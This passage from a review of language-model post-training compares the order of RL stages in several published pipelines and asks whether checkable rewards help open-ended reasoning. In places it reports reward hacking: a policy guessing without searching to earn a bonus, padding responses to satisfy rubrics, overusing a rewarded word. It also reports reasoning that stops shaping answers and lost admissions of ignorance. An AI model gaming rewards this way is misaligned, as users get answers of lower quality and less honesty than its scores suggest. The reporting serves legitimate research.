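| Code (LiveCodeBench v5) | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.2 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| Instruction following (IFBench) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| Tool use (BFCL v3) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 |

The mixture matched the specialists overall, although it trained for 1,000 steps across all five domains and each specialist trained for 400 steps on a single domain. Training the specialists and combining them into one model by distillation gave similar scores, but the mixture used 58.3% as many GPU hours.

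Lin and colleagues, by contrast, found that a mixture lagged clearly behind single-domain training in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and slightly in code. The type of reward may explain the difference, because their mixture included chat scored by a reward model and the other mixture didn't. The results of Cai and colleagues fit this explanation. But Yin and colleagues also mixed a verifier with a reward model, and their mixture did as well in chat as a run with the same amount of chat training.

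Order can also matter a great deal when every answer can be checked. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics, multiple-choice science questions, and logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, trying all six orders.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each domain | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
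| Logic, mathematics, science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 70.0 |
| Mathematics, logic, science | 82.6 | 35.9 | 83.0 | 67.1 |
| Mathematics, science, logic | 82.8 | 38.0 | 75.9 | 65.6 |
| Logic, science, mathematics | 77.0 | 29.3 | 81.7 | 62.7 |
| Science, logic, mathematics | 78.0 | 30.4 | 76.2 | 61.5 |
| Science, mathematics, logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| Mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

Every order with mathematics before science scored higher than every order with science before mathematics. When training used only these two domains, mathematics first gave 83% in mathematics and 41% in science, while science first gave 77% and 25%. Both domains had checkable answers, so reward type can't explain this difference. Mixing the domains gave the highest average, unlike in the Omni-Thinker experiment, where the staged run scored higher than joint training. Mixing also had the highest average,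 by a small margin, when puzzles of many kinds replaced logic.

These results and *To Mix or To Merge* both indicate that mixing checkable domains works well. *To Mix or To Merge* did not train on the domains in sequence, so its finding of little interference doesn't extend to sequential training.

The starting model may explain more of the disagreement. Both studies began with Qwen3-4B-Base, but Yang and colleagues did not fine-tune it before reinforcement learning. It initially scored only about 10% on the science benchmark, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so it must often have failed to give an answer that the checker could read. Reinforcement learning then had to teach the answer format as well as the science, and a later stage on mathematics could disrupt that format. The other study's fine-tuning on 14 million examples would have taught the formats in advance. The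 starting model can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because Lin and colleagues found interference in Qwen3-4B, which had already been post-trained.

The choice of metric also affects the conclusion. Chat losses look large on AlpacaEval but often small or absent on other chat benchmarks. *To Mix or To Merge* found a loss that does not appear in its accuracy scores. When the models judged whether their own solutions were right, with the full reasoning in view, the average score was 83.3 after fine-tuning but 58.1 after mixed training. Most of the specialists stayed between 77 and 83, and the one for tool use reached 91.1. So the study with the least interference in accuracy also found a serious side effect of mixing, which most of the other studies did not test for.

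Testing the rival explanations directly would require training the same model with and without prior fine-tuning, and scoring the chat prompts with a reward model in some runs and a rule in others. It would also require several chat benchmarks and a fixed amount of training on each task.

### Stages that do not commute

Two operations commute if their order makes no difference. Training updates generally don't, because the first one changes the point at which the second one's gradient is computed. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients for two tasks at the current parameters θ, and let H_A and H_B describe how each gradient changes as the parameters move. For small steps of size η,

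A then B: θ + η(g_A + g_B) + η² · H_B g_A

B then A: θ + η(g_A + g_B) + η² · H_A g_B

The difference is η² · (H_B g_A − H_A g_B), and swapping A and B reverses its sign. *Commutator Memory* (2026) studies this order-dependent difference in language models and finds that, for small enough steps, a few tokens account for most of its effect on the output.

The same approximation suggests why order matters more for stages than for mixtures. If a run has n updates on A followed by n on B, reversing the stages changes the parameters by about n² times as much as swapping a single pair of updates. If the run alternates between A and B, reversing every pair changes them by about n times as much. With 60 updates per task, the effect of order is therefore about 60 times as large for stages. The formula is inaccurate for stages as long as those in real runs, and it doesn't show which order gives the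 better model.

In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the order of training methods instead of tasks and found a large effect. They trained a 4-billion-parameter student with RLVR and with on-policy distillation from a 14-billion-parameter teacher. After RLVR, the student averaged 38.5% on seven mathematics and science benchmarks, close to the teacher's 42.1%. Distillation then lowered its accuracy to 28.4%, even as its token probabilities moved closer to the teacher's. In the opposite order, the student finished between 38.5% and 43.1%, depending on when distillation stopped. The two training datasets also swapped places, so the order of the methods wasn't the only difference. But both datasets contained mathematics problems, so a change of subject or a switch to open-ended questions can't explain the result.

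## How published training pipelines order their stages

Developers of general-purpose models train on many more kinds of task than the controlled experiments cover, and repeating a long run with its stages in another order is usually too expensive. Several developers have published the order they used and their reasons for it. Their reports show which orders have produced good models, but are weaker evidence about whether another order would have done as well.

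DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 (a family of open models from Alibaba), both from 2025, were trained on reasoning before general tasks. Since then, developers have disagreed about where RLHF belongs. At NVIDIA, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) put it first in *Nemotron-Cascade*, then trained on one domain at a time. Yang and colleagues moved it to the middle in Nemotron-Cascade 2, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super was trained on nearly everything together, with RLHF last. At Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also put RLHF last in *Rufus-Air*, after six other stages. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate model for each domain and then combining them, while *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a single mixed stage.

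All these pipelines begin with supervised fine-tuning. The table leaves out that stage and any later rounds of it.

| Model | Stages, in order | Place of RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Reasoning; reasoning and general tasks together | In the last stage |
| Qwen3 (May 2025) | Reasoning; general tasks | In the last stage |
| Nemotron-Cascade (December 2025) | RLHF; instruction following; mathematics; code; software repair | First |
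| Nemotron-Cascade 2 (March 2026) | Instruction following; science questions, tool use and structured output together; distillation; RLHF; long documents; code; software repair | Middle |
| Nemotron 3 Super (April 2026) | 21 kinds of task together; software repair; RLHF | Last, with some preference rewards from the start |
| DeepSeek-V4 (June 2026) | Separate specialists; distillation into one model | No shared stage |
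| Rufus-Air (September 2026) | Reasoning; code; instruction following; general tool use; coding agent; search agent; RLHF | Last |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (October 2026) | Distillation; reasoning, agent tasks and RLHF together | In the mixed stage |

### RLHF first

Wang and colleagues started with RLHF because their fine-tuned models were verbose and repetitive. In tests, responses were limited to 64,000 tokens, and a rambling one could hit that limit before reaching an answer. During RLHF, the limit was 12,000 tokens. The reward model scored unfinished responses as they were, usually badly, so the policy learned to be brief.

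The 14-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench v6 rose from 63.1 to 72.3 during RLHF, although the RLHF prompts included no mathematics or competitive programming. The later stage on code raised the score only from 72.4 to 74.8, so RLHF accounted for about four fifths of the pipeline's total gain on that benchmark.

Perhaps the model benefited more from the shorter responses than from the reward model's preferences. Chang and colleagues addressed verbosity during their reasoning stage with a penalty that grows as a response exceeds the length of the shortest correct one in its group, and they could leave RLHF until last. A run with the 12,000-token limit but no reward model would show how much of the benefit comes from length alone.

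RLHF also did damage. IFEval tests whether responses obey checkable instructions such as word limits, and the 14-billion-parameter model's score fell from 69.8 to 56.2. The next stage, on instruction following, raised it to 81.3 but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 93.1 to 90.2. To limit that loss, Wang and colleagues had combined the two kinds of reward:

r = 1 + 1/(1 + e^−z) if the response passes the instruction check, and 0 if it fails

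Here z is the reward model's score, normalised within the group. A response that passes the instruction check gets 1.5 if its quality is average for the group and 1.73 if it is one standard deviation above. The check alone would not measure quality.

Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning resists forgetting because the policy keeps producing its old behaviours and retains those that still earn rewards. This can protect only behaviours that the current stage's prompts call for. It also fails, as they acknowledge, when two stages reward opposite things on similar prompts. The fall in the IFEval score is an example, but the stages on mathematics, code and software repair did little further harm. The finished model scored 81.9 on IFEval and 89.5 on Arena-Hard.

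### RLHF in the middle

Nemotron-Cascade 2 trains instruction following in the first stage and applies RLHF in the fourth. Yang and colleagues had found that instruction-following training can make chat responses worse, which a later RLHF stage can correct, while RLHF now has a negligible effect on instruction following. The model's score on IFBench, a harder test of the same kind as IFEval, was 83.1 after the first stage and 82.9 at the end of the pipeline.

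RLHF had lowered the earlier model's IFEval score by 13.6 points, but the later model showed no such drop. The first pipeline ran RLHF for about 800 steps, with no KL penalty and a 72-billion-parameter reward model that scored one response at a time. The second ran it for about 30 steps, with a KL penalty of β = 0.03 and a 235-billion-parameter reward model that reasons about a pair of responses before scoring them. Any of these changes could explain the difference. Yang and colleagues themselves point to better fine-tuning data and more complex tasks, and write that the best order is "not a universal constant". Whichever explanation is right, the best order for two stages can depend on how developers run them as well as on what the stages teach.

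### Repairing losses by distillation

Even with a carefully chosen order, scores rose in some areas and fell in others. Some of the RLVR training lowered entropy and shortened the model's reasoning, which could hurt its performance in mathematics. Yang and colleagues therefore added multi-domain on-policy distillation after the first two stages to repair the losses.

It uses three teachers, all earlier or parallel versions of the same model. The mathematics teacher is the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. For chat, the teacher is that same model after RLHF, and for the other domains it is a checkpoint from the first two stages. The student responds to a prompt, and the teacher for that prompt's domain supplies an advantage for each token:

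A_t = log π_teacher(token t) − log π_student(token t)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.30 and the teacher gives it 0.60, the advantage is 0.69. If the teacher instead gives it 0.10, the advantage is −1.10. The average advantage over the student's own responses is minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, so maximising it moves the student closer to the teacher. Unlike basic GRPO, distillation gives each token its own advantage, so each response provides much more information.

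On Arena-Hard v2, the student started with 71.5 on hard prompts and 40.6 on creative writing. After 52 steps of distillation, it scored 85.5 and 71.0. RLHF from the same starting point took 160 steps to reach 80.7 and 71.2. This comparison makes distillation look more efficient than it is, because the 52 steps exclude the training of the chat teacher, which had already been through RLHF.

In mathematics, 30 steps of distillation raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 89.9 to 92.0, matching the teacher. Since the teacher was the model before reinforcement learning, the first two stages had apparently lowered accuracy by about two points, which distillation recovered. GRPO on mathematics reached 91.0 in 25 steps. On a test of 30 problems, the one-point difference between the two methods is about a third of a problem. These experiments compare distillation with other training methods and don't test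 the order of the stages. Distillation also can't repair any harm from the four stages that come after it.

Acikgoz and colleagues, by contrast, found that distillation from a separate, larger model undid much of what the student had learned from RLVR. The teachers in Nemotron-Cascade 2 were trained from the same fine-tuned model as the student, so imitating them probably changes the student less.

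*Limite 1B* (2026) describes a simpler fix for a small model whose long reinforcement learning runs became unstable because they combined a high learning rate with out-of-date responses. The developers alternated reinforcement learning with short rounds of supervised fine-tuning, then averaged the parameters of checkpoints from before and after the fine-tuning. The averaged model kept some of the abilities gained in fine-tuning and some of the behaviour learned through reinforcement learning.

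### Pipelines without an order of domains

DeepSeek went further and made distillation the way to combine all its domains. Its previous model had a mixed reinforcement learning stage. For *DeepSeek-V4*, the company trained more than ten specialists, each with fine-tuning and GRPO on its own domain, and then trained one student to minimise

w_1 · KL(π‖π_1) + … + w_N · KL(π‖π_N)

where π is the student, π_i is specialist i and w_i is that specialist's weight. No domain comes before another, so a later one can't overwrite an earlier one. The student compares its probabilities with the teacher's for every token in the vocabulary, whereas Yang and colleagues used only the token that the student had sampled. DeepSeek considers the sampled version noisy and often unstable. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash and KAT-Coder-V2 as other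 models that combine specialists by distillation.

Combining specialist models into one requires developers to train many models. *To Mix or To Merge* found that training a single model on a mixture of tasks worked about as well and took less compute, but all the tasks it tested had checkable answers. DeepSeek also trains specialists on tasks without such answers. It scores their responses using rubrics, with the model being trained as the judge, and that model learns to grade as well as to respond.

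The main stage of Nemotron 3 Super's reinforcement learning mixes 21 kinds of task, including mathematics, code, science, safety and tool use. NVIDIA found that training on one kind at a time caused severe losses on other benchmarks, while training on all of them together gave steady gains. Most of the rewards in this stage are verifiable, but a reward model trained on human preferences also supplies some throughout. Software repair has its own stage because its responses take much longer to generate, and a final RLHF stage follows.

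The severe losses are hard to reconcile with the small ones that Wang and colleagues measured after most of their single-domain stages. The closest available comparison is between Nemotron-Cascade 2 and Nemotron 3 Nano, which started from the same pretrained model, though Nano then went through joint training. Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored higher on instruction following (82.9 against 71.5 on IFBench) and on Arena-Hard v2 (83.5 against 67.7), and slightly lower on one test of tool use (52.9 against 53.8). But the two models also had different fine-tuning data, and only one had the distillation stage, so these scores don't show whether training one domain at a time was an advantage.

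### RLHF last, to limit reward hacking

Chang and colleagues order their stages mainly by how easily the policy could exploit each reward. Mathematics and code come first because programs check the answers. RLHF comes last because a reward model's score for an open-ended response is the easiest reward to exploit.

This order mostly puts checkable tasks first. But instruction following comes third, even though a judge model scores part of it and the next two stages (general tool use and the coding agent) use only rules and tests. Chang and colleagues reason that the model already follows instructions fairly well, so it has little room to game the judge. They saw no serious reward hacking in that stage. But when they added criteria for optional content in another version, the model began to write long, redundant responses that covered as many criteria as possible. The risk of reward hacking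 evidently depended on the rubric as well as the task.

A simple rule can be easier to exploit than a judge. The search stage, which comes just before RLHF, also uses a judge, but the policy learned to exploit a fixed bonus for putting an answer in the required box. It earned the bonus by guessing without searching. Chang and colleagues then removed the bonus.

Leaving RLHF until last doesn't shorten the time the policy trains against a reward it could exploit, although Rufus-Air says it does, because moving a stage doesn't change its number of steps. If RLHF comes first and the policy learns a trick for exploiting the reward, later stages may either remove the trick or build on it, whereas if RLHF comes last, the finished model keeps it. Rufus-Air's best protection may have been its short RLHF stage, since the finished model is the checkpoint from iteration 29.

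Chang and colleagues also warn that their order "does not protect earlier gains", because each stage changes the same parameters. For example, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 65.6 to 67.8 in the coding agent stage but fell back to 65.6 in the finished model. They didn't run the test between the last two stages, so either could have caused the drop.

Creative writing was Rufus-Air's weakest result. RLHF raised its win rate on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2 from 38.6% to 53.0%, still below the 60.3% of GLM-4.5-Air, the official release built on the same base model. Rufus-Air did better than GLM-4.5-Air on every other benchmark in the comparison, including the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2 (89.1% against 55.0%).

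The six stages of mostly checkable training may not have caused the model's poor writing. No earlier checkpoint has a creative writing score, so the model may have written just as badly after supervised fine-tuning. The modest recovery may also be due more to how the RLHF stage was designed than to its position in the sequence. That stage used an 8-billion-parameter reward model and prompts that mostly have short answers, and Chang and colleagues didn't try a reward model tuned for style.

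### What supports the reasons for each order

Developers give four main reasons for the order of their training stages: teaching skills that later stages need, reducing interference, limiting reward hacking and saving compute. Their evidence for these reasons varies widely.

Two teams tested whether one stage prepares the model for another. Wang and colleagues at first trained on mathematics and code before RLHF. They later found that a model trained with RLHF started mathematics training with higher scores and needed fewer steps than one that had only been fine-tuned. Chang and colleagues found that instruction-following training worked better from the reasoning checkpoint than from the fine-tuned model, especially on complex instructions. Both tests show that an earlier stage helps a later one. As with the mathematics stage in *Reasoning Curriculum*, they don't show that the same amount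 of training in a different order would produce a worse model.

Wang and colleagues tested interference most directly, by reversing the order of the RLHF and instruction-following stages for a model that can answer with or without long reasoning. They report "much worse results" but give no figures. They also tried going straight from RLHF to mathematics, without the instruction-following stage in between, and got very similar results, so order seems to matter little at that point in the pipeline. Yang and colleagues chose their order after observing which domains interfered with one another. They also found that adding other domains to the long-document stage lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks, while mixing science questions, tool use and structured output did no visible harm.

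Nobody tested the argument about reward hacking by moving the RLHF stage, but Chang and colleagues compared sources of prompts for that stage. With one set of varied and complex prompts, the reward rose slowly while science and instruction following got worse. An unfiltered version of the set they finally used made coding and instruction following worse. These experiments support choosing prompts carefully, which would matter wherever RLHF came in the pipeline. Chang and colleagues say their order worked but don't claim it is the best.

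Training on mathematics and code in separate stages can save compute. In Wang and colleagues' pipeline, running the tests for one batch of code took about 416 seconds, down from 1,172 before they sped it up. Checking mathematics answers is orders of magnitude faster. If a batch contained both, the mathematics responses would have to wait for the code tests before the model could learn from them. Separate stages avoid this wait, and so does grouping tasks with similar response lengths and checking times, as Yang and colleagues did in their mixed stage.

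Developers can also reduce the waiting without separating the domains. Nemotron 3 Super uses asynchronous training, in which some processors keep generating responses while others update the model. The drawback is that some responses come from a slightly outdated policy. Its developers still gave software repair a separate stage, so asynchronous training evidently doesn't remove the problem when one kind of task is far slower than the rest. For most other tasks, this argument for separate stages depends on the training software, and it gives little reason to put any particular stage first.

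## Whether training on checkable answers improves or distorts free-form reasoning

The developers of these pipelines judged each stage mainly by benchmark scores, which can rise while a model's reasoning gets worse in other respects. Free-form reasoning could improve in four senses:

- The model gives better answers to open-ended questions.
- Its arguments become sounder, so its conclusions follow from its reasons.
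- Its stated reasoning reflects how it actually reached the answer, a property that researchers call faithfulness.
- Its answers stay varied where many different answers would be good.

A model's answers can get better but less varied, as when it writes the same excellent wedding speech for everyone.

### Transfer from mathematics to chat

The cleanest test of transfer is in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to write out its reasoning before answering, then trained copies with GRPO for 120 steps. The copies trained on math problems scored against an answer key, real users' chat prompts scored by a reward model, or batches that alternated between the two.

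| Training after fine-tuning | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Mathematics only | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |
| Chat only | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Alternating | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |

In this run, training on mathematics problems with checkable answers improved the model's mathematics but did not measurably change its open-ended chat answers. Its AlpacaEval score fell by 1.2 points, which is too small a difference to be meaningful with 805 prompts.

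By contrast, models that start without any fine-tuning can improve at open-ended tasks when trained on mathematics. In the experiments of Yin and colleagues, this training raised one such model's AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9. Bhaskar and colleagues list results for SimpleRL-Zoo, which other researchers made from Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on mathematics. It scores 35.4 on AlpacaEval, against 4.5 for the original Qwen2.5-7B, and 53.2 in creative writing, against 39.1. (The models may have received different prompts, so this comparison is rough.) Bhaskar and colleagues still present SimpleRL-Zoo as a failure of transfer, because it scores well below their own chat-trained models. Jiang and colleagues report an average of 22.6 on open-ended benchmarks after training on mathematics alone, compared with 30.7 when they mixed in open-ended questions.

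An untrained model often rambles or never finishes, so any reward for a finished answer teaches it something useful for chat. The fine-tuned Llama model had already learned to finish its answers. The large gains therefore probably come from better basic answering rather than from mathematical reasoning carrying over to prose. Yin and colleagues reached a similar AlpacaEval score, 34.8, with only 1,000 chat prompts and a reward model, which suggests that the first 30 points are easy to get.

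Training on more checkable questions doesn't seem to raise chat scores further. General-Reasoner-4B, which started from the same model as Yin and colleagues' runs, trained on 230,000 questions from many subjects and scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Yin and colleagues' own run on 5,000 questions of the same kind scored 35.1. The low chat scores therefore don't come from short training or from training only on mathematics. They more likely come from what the answer check doesn't measure.

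Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics with GRPO and tested it on subjects outside mathematics. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 42.6% to 57.7%, and accuracy on one coding benchmark rose from 29.7% to 40.6%. To summarise transfer, they divide the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics:

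transfer index = 100 · (mean relative gain on other tasks) / (mean relative gain in mathematics)

For tasks that need little reasoning, the index is 29.3, and any value above zero counts as positive transfer. But 88% of the numerator comes from CoQA, which tests question answering about a passage. The CoQA score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Such a low starting score makes the relative gain look large, and the untrained model may have lost most of its points by answering in the wrong format. All of these tests also have known answers, so they show transfer to other checkable questions but not to open-ended prose.

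### Training a model to reason about chat prompts

To test whether reasoning before answering helps with chat at all, Bhaskar and colleagues trained models to reason about open-ended prompts directly. They first fine-tuned each model on about 6,000 examples in which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a plan and then a response. They then ran GRPO on about 7,500 prompts from real users, and a reward model scored the response without seeing the plan. The control models went through the same training without plans.

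The models that planned scored higher than the controls on the main chat benchmarks. The table shows their lead in points before and after reinforcement learning.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | WildBench, before | WildBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1 | 3.0 | 12.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.0 | 13.1 | 2.2 | 8.4 |
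| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.1 | 8.9 | 6.1 | 8.9 |

Reinforcement learning widened the lead for the two Instruct models, which already followed instructions. For the other two, much of the lead came from imitating Gemini's plans, and the lead on WildBench shrank during reinforcement learning. Creative writing scores improved in three of the four cases and fell from 84.2 to 80.9 in the fourth.

Prompting a model to plan before it answers doesn't work without training. When Bhaskar and colleagues prompted the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to plan first, its AlpacaEval score fell from 42.0 to 21.8. So reasoning can help with open-ended questions, but models seem to need practice on such questions, with a reward based on the whole response.

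Chat training that follows training on checkable answers may not fully match chat training alone. Bhaskar and colleagues gave the same chat training to OpenThinker2-7B, a strong mathematics model. Its WildBench score rose from 15.8 to 21.7, well below the 31.0 of a Qwen2.5-7B model given only the chat training. They conclude that RLVR followed by chat training isn't enough to produce a model that does well at everything. However, OpenThinker2 learned mathematics by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions, not through RLVR, so the result may reflect the effects of imitation more than those of RLVR. Yin and colleagues did use RLVR first. Adding chat training afterward raised the Arena-Hard score to the level of chat training alone but left the AlpacaEval score 12 points short.

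### What the open-ended scores measure

Nearly all of these chat scores come from judge models, which may give higher scores to long or heavily formatted responses. Chat training produces such responses. In Bhaskar and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B runs, responses grew by about 170 words with or without planning, and the control model added almost seven bullet points per response.

Length and formatting explain little of the gap between chat-trained and verifier-trained models. With Arena-Hard's optional correction for both, Yin and colleagues' chat model scored 77.0 and their mathematics model 62.8, a gap of 14.2 points compared with 15.2 without the correction.

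Such corrections can't remove every bias. The share of responses containing self-praise ("Here is a comprehensive response") rose by 22 percentage points in the planning model and 11 in the control. The share ending with an invitation to ask another question rose by 23 points in the planning model and 18 in the control. Bhaskar and colleagues also tested how readily the models would exploit a flaw by adding a bonus to the reward for using the word "absolutely". By step 70, the word appeared in 96% of the planning model's responses and 19% of the control's, and by step 100 it appeared in about 95% of both. Reasoning apparently helped the model learn to exploit the bonus sooner.

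Some reported gains are weak evidence of general improvement. The best 8-billion-parameter model outscored GPT-4o on WildBench (50.4 against 46.2) and on AlpacaEval, but it lost clearly on the second version of Arena-Hard (22.9 against 32.1), which has many mathematics and coding prompts. Its wins more likely came from learning what the judges prefer in chat responses than from being better overall. A rising training reward is weaker evidence. When Motwani and colleagues trained with a fixed rubric, the reward approached its maximum, but the win rate for stories did not consistently improve. MedCCO's open-ended results rely on overlap metrics, which cannot distinguish a diagnosis from its negation.

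Human comparisons would help, but there are few. Bhaskar and colleagues ran a blind ranking of responses to 50 WildBench prompts, in which the planning model beat the control 62% of the time. With so few prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 75%, so the result favours planning but is inconclusive. Both models had chat training. Neither this study nor Yin and colleagues' had people compare a model's open-ended answers before and after training on checkable ones. The finding that such training leaves chat quality unchanged in a fine-tuned model is therefore based entirely on judge models.

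### Following instructions and getting facts right

Instruction following is easier to measure because it doesn't need a judge model. Huan and colleagues' mathematics training barely changed accuracy on IFEval, from 69.2% to 70.0%. Fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same problems lowered it to about 42%.

Training with a reward model harmed instruction following more than training on checkable answers did. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments, GRPO on chat prompts lowered the IFEval score of the planning version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 72.3 to 57.1, and the control's from 70.8 to 61.2. They suggest that a reward model has difficulty detecting whether a response obeyed a rule such as "do not use commas". The RLHF stage of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade caused a similar loss. If a developer trains on checkable answers and then on open-ended ones, any loss in instruction following is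 therefore more likely to come from the second stage. However, the evidence is limited because it includes only one before-and-after test of mathematics training, and other models may behave differently.

The evidence on factual accuracy is thinner. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model recognises invented information, Huan and colleagues' model improved from 35.7% to 40.7% after reinforcement learning. The versions fine-tuned on worked solutions scored 2.3% and 3.3%. These scores are so low that the checker probably couldn't read the answers' format, which casts doubt on the test as a measure of factual knowledge. The test also doesn't measure how often a model invents facts in its own writing.

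### Saying "I don't know"

One clear harm of checkable rewards is that models stop admitting ignorance. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of guessing an answer correctly. A guess earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing pays however unsure the model is. If a wrong answer instead cost c points, guessing would pay only when

p − c · (1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

where p is the chance of being right. With c = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure.

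In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used PPO to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition problems. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer, such as a word problem with a necessary number removed. The prompts explicitly allowed "I don't know". Refusals fell sharply in all four models. After training, the models refused at most 8% of the unanswerable mathematics questions and at most 16% of the unanswerable factual ones, such as where all aliens are located.

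The cause is partly the reward and partly the training problems, all of which had answers. When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only refusals on those, Qwen2.5-7B refused 81% of unanswerable word problems, up from 1%. It also refused 94% of the unanswerable factual questions, although it was trained only on mathematics. The change worked for three of the four models but barely worked for the smallest. It also lowered accuracy by up to 5 percentage points on school word problems and by 3 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems.

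A refusal rate of 94% could also mean that a model refuses too much. The answerable questions in the evaluation were nearly all mathematical, so we can't tell whether the model would refuse factual questions it could answer. Because the unanswerable problems were in the mixture from the start, the experiment doesn't show whether a later stage could restore refusals.

In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) also attribute overconfidence to rewards based only on the final answer. They penalise unsupported reasoning steps and report fewer hallucinations with no general loss of accuracy.

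### Sound arguments

None of the transfer experiments above had readers grade the argument in an open-ended answer separately from the answer's overall quality, so they don't show whether training on mathematics helps a model argue better about, for example, a planning dispute. Where answers are checkable, rewarding only the answer can make the reasoning worse, as in the chess experiments of Kim and colleagues.

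Bhaskar and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to compare their best model's plans before and after chat training. Before reinforcement learning, the model tended to outline sections and subsections in order, then work through a checklist. Afterwards, it more often listed the user's constraints first, grouped related ideas and went back to revise earlier parts of the plan. Good writers also do these things, but a plan with all of these features can still support a bad argument. A direct test would have experts grade arguments from the same model before and after training, without knowing which was which.

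### Whether the stated reasoning matters to the answer

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured two properties of stated reasoning before and after RLVR. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and other checkable tasks. The first measure, causal importance, captures how much the model's answer depends on its reasoning:

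causal importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability the model gives its final answer when it is made to answer after the first k tokens of its reasoning, and p_T is the probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the probability is 85% before the model reasons and 90% at the end, each early token contributes about 0.003. If it rises from 10% to 90%, each token contributes about 0.37 until the probability begins to rise.

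The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues removed the stated answer from the reasoning, then asked GPT-4o-mini to work out the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two answers agree.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks during training, and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was largely fixed before it wrote any reasoning. Both measures rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In geometry problems, for example, the model learned to write out slopes and equations that it then used, but in matrix puzzles, its accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

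On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer immediately improved about as much as one trained to reason first. Reasoning was unnecessary on those tasks, and the reward did not encourage the model to keep it informative. Adding a reward for the two properties improved both without reducing accuracy. Fine-tuning on a small set of good solutions before RLVR also raised the measures, which then rose further during RLVR. This effect concerns the order of supervised and reinforcement learning, not the order of checkable and open-ended tasks.

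A similar remedy failed in models that take images as input. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that faithfulness generally declined during reinforcement learning. When the researchers gave credit only for right answers with consistent reasoning, the models came to rely on shortcuts.

*Of Chains and Gains* (2026) points out that work on faithfulness mostly concerns tasks with exact answers. An essay has no single answer whose probability researchers could track. The closest evidence for open-ended responses comes from Bhaskar and colleagues, who cut their Llama model's plans to fewer than 128 tokens. The model's WildBench score fell from 38.1 to 23.5, below the 33.2 scored by a control that never planned. The plans evidently affected the responses, although the score may also have fallen because the model was not used to unfinished plans.

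### Whether people can still read it

Reasoning can affect the answer and still be hard to follow. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three small models on school word problems, either with RLVR or by fine-tuning on worked solutions. Other models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed the answer it led to. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning from the RLVR versions was harder to follow than reasoning from the fine-tuned versions, even when the versions compared had similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

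Sullivan and Koller's explanation is that Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, while the other two models had to discover new behaviour. This remains a hypothesis because the experiment covered only three models. It also compared RLVR with imitation of clear solutions, not with the same model before training, so it doesn't show that RLVR made the reasoning less readable than it was before.

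Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting a model's drift from human language limits the reward it can reach. But their definition of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose human text gives the right answer 90% of the time. A model that writes exactly the same reasoning but answers correctly 99.9% of the time has a drift of 0.37. At 99.9999% the drift is 1.06, and it keeps growing without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. The theorem therefore doesn't show that accurate models must write unreadable prose. Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people usually get wrong, human-like reasoning followed by a right answer would mean that the words had changed meaning.

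### Variety

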